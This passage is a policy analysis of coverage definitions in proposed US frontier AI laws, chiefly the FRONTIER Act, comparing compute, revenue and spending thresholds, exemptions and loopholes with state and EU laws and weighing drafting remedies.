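The July bill's definitions contain several of the narrowing methods found in repair, privacy and biometric laws, but no entity-level exemption like the one Virginia gives banks and hospitals.

As with Virginia's test for data sellers, a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests. The low-revenue company has spent twice the required amount but is $5 million short on revenue. It would meet the revenue test within months if its sales kept growing. A laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing would never meet it, however capable its models became. A company with $4 billion in revenue and $30 billion in spending would avoid outside judgement of its framework.

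The definition of an affiliate refers to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it might exclude a parent that owns a laboratory directly, and the parent's revenue would then be left out. A court would probably include direct owners, but drafters could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before "through".

The definition of a frontier developer is also unclear when two companies train the same model. The bill defines a developer by a model trained "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, but doesn't specify whose computing counts. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model passes the threshold, but the first company never trained a frontier model, and the second can argue that it didn't use enough computing itself.

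The word "foundation" creates another gap, because it means a frontier model must be "designed for generality of output". This sensibly excludes a huge weather-forecasting model, but it also excludes a huge model designed only for biology. The 2024 federal bill would have covered the biology model if people in the United States could use it.

The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the duties, because the frameworks and assessments deal with that risk. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An AI agent that stole $10 million from each of 150 companies would do $1.5 billion of damage, but its developer could argue that these were 150 incidents. The June draft had no single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The state laws have one, so the July drafters may simply have copied it.

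The same definition covers help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". Elsewhere the bill excludes public information only when it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't claim the exclusion because another AI model gives the same information. The weapons clause lacks that limit. If one company released a dangerous model for anyone to download, its rivals could argue that the same help was now publicly available and that their own models added no catastrophic risk.

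It is only partly settled whether the law covers internal use. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes transparency reports as a duty that follows new releases. A model that a company used only for its own research would therefore probably not need a report. But a large developer's framework must apply to all its frontier models and cover decisions about internal use, so the gap in coverage is smaller than the definition alone suggests.

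| Method seen in earlier laws | Counterpart in the July text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part size test (Virginia privacy) | Revenue and spending both required | In the text |
| Limit on how a company obtained the data (failed Illinois amendment) | Learning from a larger model's outputs doesn't count towards 10^26 | In the text |
| Public information (privacy laws) | Weapons help that is already "publicly available" | In the text, but open to dispute |
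| Coverage by use (Virginia privacy) | Internal use isn't deployment | In the text, partly closed |
| Favourable description by the maker (Colorado's databases) | Presenting one system as several models, each below 10^26 | Possible only |
| Choice of what to count (New York City's hiring criteria) | Leaving out computing used by software that grades answers in reinforcement learning | Possible only |

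The last two rows depend on a company interpreting the text aggressively. The wording weighs somewhat against the final interpretation, because it counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which seems to include the grading. In the 7 + 4 example, leaving out 1.5 × 10^25 operations of grading would reduce the total to 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

### Who may move the thresholds

As the LessWrong post notes, the July bill lets an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This conflicts with the bill's own standard, under which the Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

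Greater efficiency can call for either a lower or a higher threshold. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, in two years a developer could match a model that now takes 10^26 operations with 2.5 × 10^25, and only a lower threshold would cover the new model. If computing instead gets 30% cheaper each year, a $110 million training run would cost about $18 million after five years, and a fixed threshold would cover much smaller companies. Under the July text, the regulator could respond to the second change but not the first.

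One argument for letting the regulator raise a threshold but not lower it is that lowering it would impose duties on companies Congress chose to leave out, and perhaps elected legislators should make that decision. But Congress acts slowly, and companies would have a reason to lobby the regulator for increases, while those who want wider coverage would have to persuade Congress to pass another law.

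### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

The two newer proposals would give the government more power. MONITOR, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, which would close the gap for internal use. MONITOR could leave that gap open, depending on how it defines release.

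Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals' powers and timing, not the definitions of a covered model or developer, so their comparison doesn't show how far either of the newer bills would reach. That reach matters more for these bills than for FRONTIER. The public loses a report when a disclosure law doesn't cover a company, but a company outside a licensing law can release a model without the approval that its competitors need.

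SAFE AI's definitions may still change. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were "continuing to seek input" on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs described the proposal as a floor for state laws and as "built to adapt as the technology changes". Whether it would adapt depends on who can change the thresholds and in which direction. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so any figure in the bill would be at least that old by then.

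As in Washington's biometric case, the sponsors have no existing law of their own to rely on, but here state laws partly fill the gap. If Congress does nothing, California's act stays in force and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Two companies have published or circulated their own federal proposals. OpenAI proposed a framework in June 2026 that would build on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework's testing requirement would be binding only as far as the government's AI testing centre had enough staff to keep up, and that the framework addressed liability for severe harms with only a single principle.

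Anthropic circulated a draft bill that became public in October. A company spokesperson told AFP that it would make frontier developers test "the most powerful models" and submit them to independent evaluation (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous release harder than it is now. These disputes are about powers and duties, and they don't show either company asking for a particular definitional exemption, though any such request to the sponsors of the current bills may have been private.

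### Small and harmless developers

The usual objection to broad definitions is that they burden people who pose no danger. Connecticut's privacy law, for example, now probably covers a gym that keeps notes on its members' injuries. The objection is weaker for frontier models because developers must knowingly spend $110 million on computing to reach the threshold, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories. The sponsors of the July bill gave a similar answer in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), which ties coverage to large AI spending.

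The objection is stronger for companies that modify other people's models. Under a rule that counts all earlier training, a startup that spent $50,000 adapting a model already over 10^26 operations could count as the developer of a frontier model. Senate Bill 1047 addressed this with its $10 million floor, and California's current act covers only developers that used more than 10^26 operations themselves. The current act's approach protects the startup, but it also leaves neither of the two companies that share the work responsible.

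The objection would also get stronger as computing became cheaper. The best reply is to keep the definition broad and vary the duties. Under California's approach, a small developer of a frontier model must report a serious incident but need not publish a full framework. The reporting duty adds little burden if nothing goes wrong, and it gives the state some information about a company that a revenue test in the basic definition would have excluded from the law.

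### Drafting protections and their costs

Legislators have already tried most of the protections that would close these openings, in one law or another. Each has a price.

California's act counts the computing used in every stage of training. A company that builds on another company's model therefore needs to know how much computing went into the original, which its developer may not disclose.

Legislators could cover distilled models, as New York's legislature did in the version it passed, with a $5 million floor. Distillation is hard to prove because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so nearly every new model learns something from older ones. New York's definition therefore required the smaller model to have abilities similar to the larger one's, which means that somebody has to test both. To also cover outsiders who copy a model, legislators would have to exempt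 distilled models from the spending test for developers.

Legislators could let a regulator add models below the compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose such a risk. The power to designate smaller models addresses the concern in Newsom's veto message about small but dangerous models. However, developers lose the certainty that is the main attraction of a compute threshold, and the regulator needs staff who can judge what a model can do.

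Thresholds should be able to move both up and down. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027. Senate Bill 53 has a state department recommend changes to the legislature every year, and the 2024 federal bill would have had the Commerce Secretary do the same for Congress at least every two years. Recommendations leave the decision to elected legislators, who may ignore them. An agency can act faster, but it can also narrow a law, as New York City's agency did with its hiring rules.

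Exemptions should cover only the activity that justifies them. The RAISE Act as passed exempted universities only to the extent that they were doing academic research. A university that sold access to its model would have lost the exemption for that work. The drawback is disputes over mixed cases, such as a laboratory funded by a company that plans to sell the result.

**Lawmakers could require companies to justify their exemptions.** Colorado's 2024 AI act did this for its regulatory exemptions. The EU's act requires a company to document why it thinks a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. A similar rule for frontier models could require any developer that used more than, say, half the threshold number of operations to file its count and its reasons for thinking it was exempt. The developer of the 7 + 4 model would have to file even if it believed that the later training didn't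 count. A regulator could then dispute the calculation before the model was released. Few companies would have to file, but the government would have to keep their commercially sensitive training figures secure.
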